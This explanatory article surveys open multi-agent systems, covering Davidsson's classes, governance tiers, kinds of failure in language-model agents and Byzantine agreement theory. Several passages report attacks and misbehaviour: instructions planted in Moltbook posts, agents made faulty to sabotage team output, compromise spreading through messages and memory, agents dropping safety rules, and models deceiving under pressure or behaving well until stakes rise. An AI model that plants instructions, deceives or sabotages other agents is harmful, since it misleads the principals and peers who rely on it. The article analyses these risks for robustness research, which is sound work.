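# Open multi-agent systems: robustness against malicious or faulty participants, and the trade-off with predictability

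## What makes a multi-agent system open

An open multi-agent system is a group of interacting computer programs that outsiders' programs may join and leave. No single party controls its design. The World Wide Web is the largest example, since anyone can connect a browser or a server to it without asking permission. Computer scientists have studied open systems for decades, and economists have studied similar markets for longer, because some participants will be broken, selfish or hostile, and people who rely on the system usually cannot tell which ones.

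### Agents, principals and systems

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, all on someone else's behalf. Examples include a program that bids in an online auction and the software that steers a driverless car. Many recent agents make their decisions using a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Australian government commissioned from the research organisation Gradient Institute, describes how such an agent works. The model plans a step towards its task, the surrounding software turns that plan into an action such as a search or a payment, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next step. Under the study's definition, a program that answers one question and stops is not an agent,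 because it never adjusts to the results of its actions.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. When something goes wrong, people reasonably hold the principal accountable. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and legal liability do not deter an agent, whose identity may last no longer than a single job. These penalties may well deter the company that sent it, but only if someone can identify that company.

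Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when the behaviour of one can depend on what another does. The channel between them may be a message, a direct call from one program to another, or a file that both can edit. Ten copies of an agent that work on unrelated jobs and can't see each other's work are not a system, but they become one if they share a folder, and can then develop habits that nobody designed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' plain-language summary of the Gradient study, describes an example from a public experiment. One agent referred to a contact list that did not exist and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents took the empty file as evidence that a real list had been corrupted and put all their efforts into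 recovering it, although humans told them repeatedly that there had never been one. Someone who inspected any one of those agents on its own would probably not have predicted this.

### Three things that "open" can mean

People use the word "open" for three properties of a multi-agent system: anyone may join it, its membership changes over time, or its participants' inner workings are unknown. The three often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but a system can have any one of them without the other two.

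A system with free entry can still leave participants with very little uncertainty about how the others work, even when they are strangers. For example, a programming contest might accept entries from anybody until a deadline, publish the source code of every entry, and then let the programs play against one another for a week. Once play begins, the set of contestants is fixed, and each contestant can read exactly how every rival will decide.

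Control engineers usually call a multi-agent system open when its membership changes. Hendrickx and Martin (2017), in *Open Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term for systems in which agents arrive and depart while the process is still running. In their model, each agent holds a number. At most steps, two randomly chosen agents both replace their numbers with the average of the two. With probability p, however, a random agent leaves instead, and a newcomer with a new random number takes its place. All agents, including newcomers, follow the same averaging rule, yet the group never settles.

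The mathematics shows by how much it misses. Without replacements, each averaging step removes on average a fraction 1/n of the remaining variance (the spread of the numbers) in a group of n agents, so disagreement dwindles to nothing. With replacements, the expected variance approaches

σ² × 2p(n − 1) / (p + 2n − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the numbers that newcomers bring. For a large group this is close to pσ². In a group of 25 where one step in twenty is a replacement, the formula gives a lasting disagreement of about 4.9% of σ². That is small, but it does not go away however long the agents keep averaging. Hendrickx and Martin conclude that a designer may do better with a method that keeps an approximately right answer most of the time than with one that would reach the exact answer if only the membership stopped changing. So turnover has a price even where everyone is honest and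 competent.

An agent's inner workings can be unknown to others even in a system of two agents. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent under a contract between the two firms. Nobody else may join and neither side changes, yet neither firm can inspect the other's agent, its instructions or its current state. Reid and colleagues list this opacity between organisations among the conditions that make failures more likely. They note that each firm's logs and monitoring normally stop at its own boundary, which would leave each firm with only part of the record if the deal went wrong.

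A fully open multi-agent system combines free entry, turnover and opacity. Free entry makes it uncertain who the newcomers are, and turnover makes what participants have learned about one another go out of date. Opacity is arguably the worst of the three for anyone who wants guarantees, because it is no longer safe to assume, as the averaging model does, that every participant follows the rule.

### Davidsson's four classes

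Few real systems are fully open or fully closed. In 2001 the computer scientist Paul Davidsson sorted collections of interacting software agents, which he called artificial societies, into four classes according to how an outsider can take part.

| Class | How an outsider takes part | When the set of agents becomes known | Can anyone monitor the whole? | Does someone own the environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
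| Open | Starts interacting with any member | Never | No | No |
| Semi-open | Brings an agent, which a gatekeeper may admit | While the system runs | Partly | Yes |
| Semi-closed | Asks the owner to create an agent of a ready-made type | While the system runs | Yes | Yes |
| Closed | Cannot | When designers build the system | Yes | Yes |

Davidsson's central claim is that open societies support openness and flexibility, while closed ones support stability and trustfulness. The designers of a closed system can specify which agents interact and why, so they know what to expect, and each agent can assume the others are benevolent. In an open system, nobody can list the participants, so nobody can check whether they follow the rules, which makes the rules hard to enforce. Control therefore shifts towards the people who own and design the individual agents.

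The two middle classes, semi-open and semi-closed societies, are attempts to combine some advantages of open and closed ones. In a semi-open society, an agent may enter if it follows certain stated restrictions "or, at least, promises to do so", as Davidsson puts it. The qualification matters because many gatekeepers can obtain only a promise. The society becomes slightly less open but gains a visible boundary and a register of who is inside. A semi-closed society is less flexible than a semi-open one. An outsider can still have an agent there, but only one that the owner supplies and runs, so the owner knows every type of behaviour that can occur. Davidsson thought this was about as open as a society could become while its owner still controlled the overall architecture. He also saw that if the owner writes and runs the agent and the outsider only sets its goal, it is unclear who is responsible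 for what the agent does.

Davidsson argues all of this from examples. He did not define a scale for flexibility or trustfulness, or measure either one, so his claim is best taken as a plausible ordering of the four classes that still needs testing.

The four classes still fit present-day systems. The business-software company ServiceNow sells an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to specialised agents across a client's departments. Used purely in-house, this system is closed. Automatic bidding on the auction site eBay is semi-closed. A buyer states the highest price they would pay, and a bidding program that eBay wrote and runs raises the offer for them, competing with identical programs that act for rival buyers. A stock exchange such as Nasdaq is semi-open because trading firms connect programs that the exchange did not write, but only after becoming members and accepting the exchange's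 rules, or finding a member to trade through. The web, Davidsson's own example of an open system, is still open. It now includes agents that private users run with OpenClaw, a freely available framework for agents that pursue open-ended requests, and these agents join the web by sending their first request.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is harder to classify. It has an operator that could act as a gatekeeper, so it is nominally semi-open. But Reid and colleagues cite a January 2026 risk assessment that found 506 attempts within 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in its posts, and a separate disclosure that people could alter existing posts without proving who they were. A gatekeeper adds stability only if it actually checks, and the existence of an operator is poor evidence that it does.

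### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues instead sort systems of language-model agents into three tiers, according to the least amount of common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as with an internal help desk whose agents classify requests and reset passwords. Trust is based on the organisation knowing where each agent came from. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. Each organisation governs only its own agents, and trust depends on the shared agreement and common infrastructure, such as a register of identities. Open environments have no central authority, and an agent may meet a counterparty on the web about which it has no information. Distrust is the default there, and an agent relies only on claims it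 has verified.

On this account, organisations in the open tier can either restrict their agents to few tools and narrow goals, or adopt voluntary standards and deal only with agents that demonstrably meet them, creating a shared framework ad hoc. Reid and colleagues call the second approach polycentric governance. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources concedes that the infrastructure this approach requires is not yet widely established.

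The schemes largely agree at the two ends. A closed society falls under singular governance, and an open society is an open environment. The first match is inexact because Davidsson's designers of a closed society know every agent when they build it, whereas an organisation with singular governance may let its agents start new agents during a job and still govern them all.

Davidsson's classes and the governance tiers differ in the middle of the range. Semi-open societies resemble federated governance, since both involve strangers' agents and common rules, and the stock exchange fits both descriptions. The manufacturer and its supplier have a federated arrangement because their two agents share a contract, but no newcomer can enter, so by Davidsson's test it is hardly open at all. His classes depend on who may enter, while the tiers depend on what binds those already dealing with each other,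 so a consortium can have elaborate common rules and still be closed to newcomers.

Semi-closed societies have no tier of their own in Reid and colleagues' scheme. eBay governs all of its bidding programs, which suggests singular governance. But the programs act for buyers competing for the same item, and Reid and colleagues introduce conflicts of interest between principals only at the federated tier. They more or less assume that whoever governs an agent is also the party it serves. Davidsson's older scheme makes the more useful distinction for the many services in which a platform runs agents for its customers.

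A system can become open without anyone deciding to open it. The newer scheme handles this danger better than Davidsson's definition of a closed society, which rules it out. A company may build a customer-service agent assuming that its users will be human. If a customer sends an agent instead, an outsider's agent has become part of the system, and the company may face failures that belong to the federated or open tiers while still believing that its system is in the first tier. Reid and colleagues explicitly warn about this case and report that consumers' agents have begun to use such services.

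### Why anyone would want one

Most people keep their multi-agent systems closed. Davidsson observed that the large majority of the systems of his day were closed. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another deliberately and kept public-facing agents on narrow tasks. These consultations cannot show how common open systems are worldwide, but they suggest that businesses see the risk of openness.

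Openness is useful because a closed system can contain only what its owner thought to put into it. No company could have written every site on the web, and a market limited to one firm's agents is barely a market. A buyer's agent becomes more useful with each seller it can reach, including sellers that did not exist when the agent was written. Organisations also have less choice about openness than they used to. Their partners, customers and suppliers are acquiring agents of their own, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources expects these agents to interact more and more across organisational boundaries. A firm that refuses all contact with outside agents may therefore turn away some of its customers.

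Anyone who builds an open system, or sends an agent into one, has to determine what the system can still guarantee when some participants misbehave, and how many such participants it can tolerate. They have to decide whom to admit, and on what evidence, when they can't inspect a newcomer's code or rely on its promises. They also need to know what they give up by admitting strangers, in particular whether a system that adapts to any participant can remain predictable.

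## Faulty, selfish, malicious and compromised participants

How much misbehaviour a system can withstand depends on the kind of misbehaviour. A marketplace that copes with agents that crash may be defenceless against agents that lie, so designers first have to say which kinds they are protecting against.

### Five kinds of misbehaviour

Most of what an agent can do wrong falls into five kinds, which can be ordered roughly by difficulty. Suppose an agent reports a warehouse's stock to several buyers' agents.

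Stopping is the easiest fault to handle. The agent crashes and sends nothing more, but everything it sent before the crash was correct. The buyers' agents can wait for a fixed time and then carry on without it.

An agent that omits messages keeps running, but some of its reports don't arrive. This causes more trouble than a crash because the buyers' agents can end up with different information. For example, one receives the report that the warehouse is empty, while another doesn't and keeps placing orders.

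An honest error is a wrong message that nobody intended, such as when an agent misreads a spreadsheet and reports 400 pallets instead of 40.

A self-interested deviation is one in which an agent breaks a rule to benefit its principal. For example, the agent reports 400 pallets so that its principal wins the order and can buy in the rest later. The message is as wrong as the honest error, but a designer who knows what the principal wants can work out which rules the agent is likely to break, and may be able to make breaking them unprofitable.

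Arbitrary behaviour, which computer scientists call Byzantine, has no limits. A Byzantine agent may report 400 pallets to one buyer and none to another, cooperate with other hostile agents, and act at the most damaging moment, even at a loss to its own principal. Every other kind of misbehaviour is a special case of this one. The intermediate kinds are less strictly ordered, because a random error can do things that no selfish agent would choose to do.

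A lost message is much easier to notice than an incomplete or altered one. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged messages between language-model agents in more than 29,000 runs of web, programming and office tasks. They counted a failure as silent if the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble and went wrong later. None of the failures was silent when the message carrying the final evidence was lost or missed its deadline. But 76.2% were silent when messages arrived with pieces missing, and 26.3% when the content was altered. In one run, a checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required items of evidence because it still looked normal.

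A language-model agent does not stay in one class, since it may answer correctly at one time, fail to respond at another and give a wrong answer at a third. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares an agent that stalls with a computer that crashes, and an agent that makes things up with a computer that returns corrupted results. But it adds that the classical theory often assumes well-defined failures, whereas a language model's failures can involve the meaning of its output and occur by chance.

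### Telling fault from malice

Observers can see an agent's messages but not the reasons for them, and even technical causes are hard to tell apart. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, lost data, irregular delays, a temporary network break and a reset connection all produced a timeout. An agent that has gone quiet may have crashed, or it may be slow, disconnected or withholding information. A malicious agent also has an incentive to make its misbehavior look accidental.

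*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language-model agents recognise deliberate deception. Eight agents played Werewolf, a party game in which two secret werewolves eliminate a player each night, and the whole group debates and votes each day on whom to exile. Among the six honest players, a seer can secretly check one player's role each night and a doctor can protect one player. The werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the honest side won 10, and 20 had no winner. On average, 60.1% of observers flagged a werewolf's statement as deceptive, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary villager's. But they flagged the seer and the doctor about as often as the werewolves (61.8% and 60.5%). Both have good reasons to withhold information, and the other players apparently mistook this for lying.

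The 70% is better evidence of poor detection than of skilful lying. If the group exiled a random player every day, and the seer and doctor did nothing, the werewolves would win about 77% of games because the rules favour them. Agarwal and colleagues do not name the model, and they give a total of 7,320 statements in one place and 324 in another. They also treated the speakers' own labels as the truth about which statements were deceptive, although ordinary villagers labelled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive. Still, suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over a game, while suspicion of villagers stayed at around 45%, so longer observation seems to help.

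Penalties deter malice more directly than they prevent faults. A large enough fine can make lying unprofitable, but it can't directly correct a fault such as misreading a spreadsheet. It may persuade the agent's principal to test the agent more carefully, which helps only with faults the principal could have prevented. The difference between fault and malice also matters for repair, because a faulty agent's principal will usually welcome a report of the problem, while a malicious agent's principal learns from it which trick to avoid next time.

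A false accusation can lead an agent to undo correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes tests in which someone blames an agent for a fault it did not cause. In one, a person acting as an infrastructure leader claims that an approved network setting caused a fault. Over-correction rates ranged from 12.5% to 60.1% across the models. When weaker models over-corrected, they mostly confessed and then made the harmful change. When the strongest models did so, they had mostly already recovered the evidence that their work was right, as Claude Opus 5 had in 11.5% of runs. The accusers were people, but an open system in which any agent may accuse any other would presumably create the same pressure.

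With a guarantee against Byzantine behaviour, nobody needs to diagnose why an agent misbehaves. For example, if a group of agents reaches the right decision whatever any three of its members do, it doesn't matter whether those three are faulty or have been bribed. However, the group needs more sound members for this guarantee than it would need to survive three crashes.

### Two hard cases

Reid and colleagues list fabricated answers, misstated confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the wording of a request among the common weaknesses of language models. When a language-model agent confidently states a falsehood, it is an honest error, since nobody asked for it and nobody gains from it, but it can be as bad as Byzantine behaviour for the agents that receive it. For example, two buyers who word the same question slightly differently may get contradictory answers, which is what a Byzantine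 agent would send to set them against each other. A designer should therefore treat an agent that makes such errors as Byzantine when deciding how many wrong answers the system has to survive, and as faulty when deciding whether a penalty would achieve anything.

It is also unclear what "on purpose" means for such an agent. Reid and colleagues write of agents "colluding" or "competing", but stress that these words describe patterns of behaviour and do not imply human-like intent. It is usually more useful to ask what the agent's principal, or whoever else gave it instructions, was trying to achieve.

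That advice is harder to follow with an agent that behaves well until the stakes are high. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models deceived people without being told to, and others in which models often deceived under pressure, no matter how truthful they were on ordinary tests.

A sales agent might fill 200 small orders correctly, then accept payment for a very large one and deliver nothing. Its principal may have planned this from the start and used the small orders to build trust, or the agent's software may be unable to process an order that large. The records would look the same in both cases. Checking who gained helps somewhat, because a bug is as likely to lose the money as to keep it, but a single case is rarely enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the small orders were poor evidence of how the agent would handle the large one, because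 none of them put it in the same situation.

### Agents that fail together

Robustness guarantees usually apply only if no more than a certain number of participants misbehave. How likely that condition is to hold depends on whether the participants fail independently. Suppose a system of ten agents survives up to three failures, and each agent fails on 5% of tasks. If the failures are independent, four or more agents fail together on about one task in a thousand. If all ten agents run on one model and always fail on the same tasks, the system fails on one task in twenty, about fifty times as often.

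Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, estimated how many independent forecasters a group of similar agents is worth. If ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors, N agents are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0 the answer is N, and with ρ = 1 it is one agent, however large the group. Ten agents on the small model Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of about 0.70, which makes them worth about 1.4 forecasters. Adding more barely helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4 here. In the experiment, markets of 5 to 40 such agents were no more accurate than a single agent.

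Part of the cause is preference training, a step after initial training in which developers adjust most models towards the answers that people or other models prefer. This step raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 for one model with 70 billion parameters. In another test, giving agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. Using agents from different model families lowered it to 0.40, at which ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, because Begin and colleagues used mostly small models and only questions with two possible answers, many of them about common misconceptions.

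Larger comparisons suggest that the problem is general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a public leaderboard of 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same developer, or with the same basic design, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers and had different designs.

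The same researchers simulated how this could affect a job market in which each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20% got none. Some of this overlap is reasonable, since a weak application should do badly everywhere, but applying to 20 employers with different models is far from having 20 independent chances.

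*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how similar the models are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so a surprising outcome would push their errors in the same direction even if the models had nothing else in common.

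Correlation also weakens the common safeguard of having one agent check another's work. If the checker would have given the same wrong answer, it marks that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models for this reason, particularly models from the same developer as the judge. A hostile participant can also exploit the correlation, because a message that misleads one agent will probably mislead every copy of that agent.

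### What one faulty agent costs a team

How much harm a single bad agent does depends partly on how the agents are connected. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six existing teams of language-model agents, covering three kinds of structure. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, all the agents talk to one another as equals. In a hierarchical team, a higher-level agent directs or judges others that also talk among themselves. The teams wrote short programs, solved arithmetic puzzles with hidden traps, translated Chinese sentences and judged which of two texts was better.

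The researchers made one agent in each team faulty, in one of two ways. In the first, a language model rewrote the agent's instructions so that it kept doing its job but added errors that were hard to spot. In the second, the agent worked normally, but software intercepted its messages and replaced about a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The other agents didn't know anything was wrong. The table gives average scores out of 100.

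| Structure | Model | No faulty agent | Rewritten instructions | Altered messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | GPT-3.5 | 55.6 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Linear | GPT-4o | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 |
| Flat | GPT-3.5 | 54.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 |
| Flat | GPT-4o | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 |
| Hierarchical | GPT-3.5 | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 |
| Hierarchical | GPT-4o | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 |

Averaged over both models and both methods, linear teams lost 23.7 points, flat teams 10.5 and hierarchical teams 5.5. When one agent's instructions were rewritten, linear teams scored lower on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5, although GPT-4o is the better model. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger losses on GPT-4o to its skill at following instructions, which makes it more effective at sabotage.

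Losses were greatest in programming, at 22.6 points, and smallest in translation, at 4.7. They also depended on whether the team could detect the errors. One linear team, Self-collaboration, runs its code before accepting it. Syntax errors barely lowered its score, from 76.2 to 75.6, but errors that let the program run and do the wrong thing lowered it to 40.9. Occasionally a deliberate error helped, because another agent noticed it and asked for a correction, which also fixed an older mistake.

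Two defences together recovered nearly all of Self-collaboration's losses. The researchers told every agent to challenge what it received, and they added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. Rewritten instructions had cut the team's score to 43.3, and the defences raised it to 75.0. The inspector would be a problem in an open system, because all the participants would have to trust it and somebody would have to own it.

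The main tests are not enough reason to give an open system a hierarchy, because the faulty agent was always one that did the work, and the agent in charge was sound. When Huang and colleagues corrupted the agents that give instructions in two non-hierarchical teams, the losses were larger than when they corrupted the agents that follow them. In the hierarchical team AgentVerse, the arithmetic score was 16 with a faulty solver and 2 when the planner was faulty as well. An outsider who gets the top position in a hierarchy can probably do more harm than one who joins a group of equals.

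Nobody appears to have replicated the study directly on current models. The researchers themselves found that the same team structure did best with Llama 3.1 70B, although with that model flat teams did slightly worse than linear ones when messages were altered. *ResMAS* (2026) found that resilience generally rose with more agents and more links between them, and that a hierarchical layout did better than a centralised one.

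Zhou and colleagues' results seem to contradict Huang and colleagues', but the two studies use the same names for different team structures. With damaged messages, Zhou and colleagues' flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, while their linear and hierarchical teams completed 3.3% and 3.2%. Their hierarchical team had one supervisor and one worker, so a lost message left the supervisor with nothing. Their flat team was a linear team with an extra link that carried the worker's evidence directly to the decision-maker. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchical teams, the top agent received several versions of the answer from agents that had done the same job. In both studies, the structure that gave the decision-maker a second source performed best.

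The extra link in Zhou and colleagues' flat team protects against a damaged message, because it carries a copy from before the damage, but not against a faulty worker, whose mistakes would arrive by both routes. To guard against a faulty worker, the decision-maker needs a second worker, preferably one that runs on a different model.

### Agents that turn after admission

An agent can be sound when it joins and become harmful later. A compromised agent is one sent by an honest principal that someone else now controls. Language-model agents are particularly easy to compromise because they receive both instructions and information as text. An agent that reads a supplier's message to learn a price may also obey an instruction the supplier included.

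Sometimes an ordinary argument is enough to change what other agents do. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) had three language-model agents answer multiple-choice questions. Each agent answered alone, read the others' answers and revised its own, and the majority answer became the group's answer. One of the three was instructed to defend a particular wrong answer. The group's accuracy generally dropped by between 10% and almost 40%, and adding more agents or rounds made little difference.

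Some of this loss comes from the adversary's own vote. The adversary already votes in the first round, so the change in the majority's accuracy between the first and last rounds is a better measure of persuasion. Accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points in groups using GPT-3.5. In groups using GPT-4o, it changed by between −6 and +9 points, and members agreed with the adversary less at the end than at the beginning. These are models from 2024, and later ones may be better both at resisting bad arguments and at making them.

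In other tests, honest agents have withstood much higher proportions of adversaries. Begin and colleagues ran debates among ten agents on two-answer questions. Accuracy was 74.0% with one adversary, 67.3% with five and 44.0% with nine, compared with 70.2% for a single agent working alone. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that teams of seven language-model agents still reached good answers to school mathematics problems when six members were malicious, whereas teams of traditional programs could withstand two or three at most. In the same paper's test of whether models handle sensitive-sounding requests properly, final accuracy ranged from 34% to 94% depending on how the agents were connected.

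A likely explanation is that an agent can redo school arithmetic itself and ignore the other six. It can't do this when the answer depends on facts that only the other participants have, such as how many pallets a warehouse holds. Most dealings between strangers' agents depend on such facts, so the results for mathematics are a poor guide to how well an open market would tolerate faulty or malicious participants.

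A compromised agent can compromise others. Huang and colleagues summarise two experiments from 2024. In one, harmful behaviour spread between agents through their conversations and stored memories. In the other, a single message from one agent made all the others drop their safety rules. Compromise can also spread through shared files and tools, including registries from which agents download new tools. These can be more dangerous than messages because the text remains after its author has left, and agents that join later will read it. The spread itself doesn't require an attacker, as shown by the agents that searched for a non-existent contact list.

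Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many other agents each compromised agent compromises before someone stops it. If the average is 1.5, the tenth round of spread will add about 58 compromised agents. With an average of 0.6, the outbreak dies out after an average of 2.5 cases in total, including the first agent. The higher figure is more likely if all the agents run on the same model, because a message that works on one of them will usually work on the rest.

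A check at admission therefore cannot guarantee how an agent will behave later. If a newcomer passes all of 300 test tasks, its owner can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of tasks. But the claim assumes that later tasks resemble the tests and that the agent stays the same. An agent that behaves well until a large payment is at stake breaks the first assumption. An agent breaks the second if it is compromised or if its principal replaces the underlying model after admission. Even a perfectly accurate test of each newcomer would miss a weakness that hundreds of admitted agents share, since each would pass. A gatekeeper who wants to rely on its members' conduct has to keep checking them after they join.

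## Reaching agreement when some participants lie

Suppose several buyers' agents want to divide a warehouse's stock. The warehouse's agent tells one buyer that it has 400 pallets and another that it has none. The buyers can discover the inconsistency by comparing what they heard, but one of them may lie about what it was told. Computer scientists have worked out exactly how many liars a group can contain while its honest members can still agree. These results are among the strongest guarantees an open system can have, but they depend on conditions that many open systems don't meet.

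A liar here means any Byzantine participant, whether or not it intends to deceive.

### The Byzantine generals problem

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) studies groups of computers that each hold a private value, such as a clock time or a sensor reading. Each message goes from one computer to another, and an unknown few of the computers may send anything, while the rest are honest. Every honest computer has to compile a list with one value for each member of the group. These lists must be identical and must give the true value for each honest member, but the entry for a dishonest member can be anything.

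The honest computers can reach agreement without working out who the liars are. Once they have identical lists, each can apply the same fixed rule, such as taking the median (the middle value), and they will all get the same result.

The same researchers, Lamport, Shostak and Pease, later turned the problem into a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In the story, generals camped around a city communicate only by messenger and must agree on whether to attack, but some of them may be traitors. In a later note, Lamport recalled that he wrote the paper mainly to give the problem its new name.

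The story reduces the problem to a single sender. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and two conditions must hold:

- All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant follows the order he sent.

If a group can do this, it can compile the full list by repeating the procedure with each member as commander. Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives unaltered, that its recipient knows who sent it, and that a general notices when an expected message is missing. So a traitor can put whatever he likes in his own messages but can't interfere with messages between two other generals.

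### Why three generals are too few and four are enough

One member of a group made up of a commander and two lieutenants may be a traitor. The commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to consider both that the commander gave conflicting orders and that Lieutenant 2 is lying.

If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, he is lying about his order. The commander is loyal, so Lieutenant 1 must attack.

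If the commander is the traitor, he sent the two lieutenants different orders, and Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth. But Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he can't tell the two cases apart and must attack in this one as well.

Lieutenant 2 can reason in the same way. He received an order to retreat and hears that Lieutenant 1 received an order to attack, so he must retreat. When the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, which breaks the first condition. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the traitor can repeat his lies. Pease and colleagues proved that three members cannot tolerate one liar even if they exchange messages forever. Lamport wrote in a note on the 1980 paper that people had generally assumed until then that three computers were enough.

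With a third lieutenant, the group can solve the problem in two rounds. The commander sends his order to all three lieutenants. Each lieutenant then tells the other two what he received, and follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If there is no majority, he retreats.

Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, and Lieutenant 3 is the traitor. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander and from Lieutenant 2, so he attacks no matter what Lieutenant 3 claims. Lieutenant 2 attacks for the same reason.

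If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on their orders truthfully. Each lieutenant therefore has the same three orders, even if they conflict, and reaches the same decision.

The general rule is that a group of n members can tolerate f liars only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

It takes four members to tolerate one liar, seven to tolerate two and ten to tolerate three. Lamport and colleagues derive this rule from the case of three generals, who can't tolerate even one traitor. Suppose six generals could tolerate two traitors. Three generals could then use the six-general procedure by each playing the parts of two generals. One traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the procedure would still work. Three generals would then be able to tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. The same argument shows that no group of 3f or fewer generals can tolerate f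 traitors.

The same limit applies to rough agreement. Lamport and colleagues show that just as many generals are needed even if they only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

Tolerating more liars also takes more time and messages. A group needs at least f + 1 rounds to tolerate f liars. In the 1982 procedure, one commander's order requires 9 messages among four generals (tolerating one traitor), 156 among seven (two traitors), and 3,609 among ten (three traitors). Later procedures need far fewer, but this growth shows why designers are reluctant to set f much higher than they think necessary.

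### Signatures, shared channels and late messages

The limit of 3f + 1 depends on the traitor's ability to misreport what someone else told him. A digital signature, which only the sender can produce but anyone can check, prevents this. If Lieutenant 2 claims that the commander ordered a retreat, he has to show a retreat order signed by the commander. If he can show one, and Lieutenant 1 has a signed order to attack, the two lieutenants have proof that the commander is a traitor, and both can retreat.

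Pease and colleagues found that if members sign their messages, the honest ones can agree on a list however many liars there are. This isn't always useful, since most of the list would be lies if most members were liars. If the group then decides by majority vote or by taking the median, it needs more honest members than liars, or at least 2f + 1 members in total, where f is the number of liars. Lamport's note on the 1980 paper gives the same figure.

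Agreement is even simpler on a shared broadcast channel, where everyone hears every message. The warehouse's agent can still lie about its stock, but it has to tell all the buyers the same lie. After one round, every honest member has the same list.

Late messages make the problem harder. The generals can treat silence as a fault only because they know the longest time a messenger could take. The internet has no such limit, so a silent agent may only be slow. An agent can't wait to hear from all n members because f of them may never answer, so it has to act once it has heard from n − f. Another agent may act on messages from a different set of n − f members. The two sets share at least n − 2f members. To rule out contradictory decisions, they must share at least one honest member, so n − 2f must be at least f + 1. In a group of three with one liar, for example, the two sets might share only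 the liar. The group therefore needs n ≥ 3f + 1 again, even with signatures.

Delays also make it necessary to distinguish safety from liveness. A system is safe if it never decides wrongly, for example by letting two honest agents decide differently. It is live if it always decides something eventually. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) defines liveness for a service that runs on several computers as the eventual completion of every request from a non-faulty client, under the designers' stated assumptions. Either guarantee is easy to provide alone, since a group can be safe by never deciding anything, or live by having each member toss a coin.

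If messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic procedure can guarantee both safety and liveness, even when the only possible fault is one agent stopping. Procedures that use random choices can avoid this result by making an endless delay vanishingly unlikely. Many practical systems always guarantee safety, but guarantee liveness only while the network is working reasonably well. Putting safety first is usually better for a market, because a buyer can retry a stalled order but may never recover money paid to two sellers.

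### Agents that hear only their neighbours

In a large system, an agent may hear from only a few neighbours, but it can still gradually reach agreement with the whole group by repeatedly moving its own number towards its neighbours' numbers. Plain averaging is a risky way to do this. Suppose an agent holds the number 12 and its neighbours report 10, 13, 14 and 100. The average of all five is 29.8, more than twice any of the first four. If the neighbour that reported 100 is lying and never changes its number, it will eventually pull the whole group towards 100.

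Heath LeBlanc and colleagues analysed a filtering rule for this situation in 2013. Let F be the largest number of liars that any honest agent may have among its neighbours. Each agent discards the F highest reported values above its own, or all the values above its own if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F lowest values below its own, then averages the remaining values with its own. In the example, with F = 1, the agent discards 100 and 10 and averages 12, 13 and 14 to get 13.

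The rule works without identifying the liars. If a liar's value is above the agent's own and survives the filter, the agent must have discarded F values at least as high. There are at most F liars and one liar's value was kept, so at least one of the discarded values came from an honest neighbour. The lie is therefore no higher than some honest value, and the same reasoning applies to low values. A liar can shift the average only within the range of honest values.

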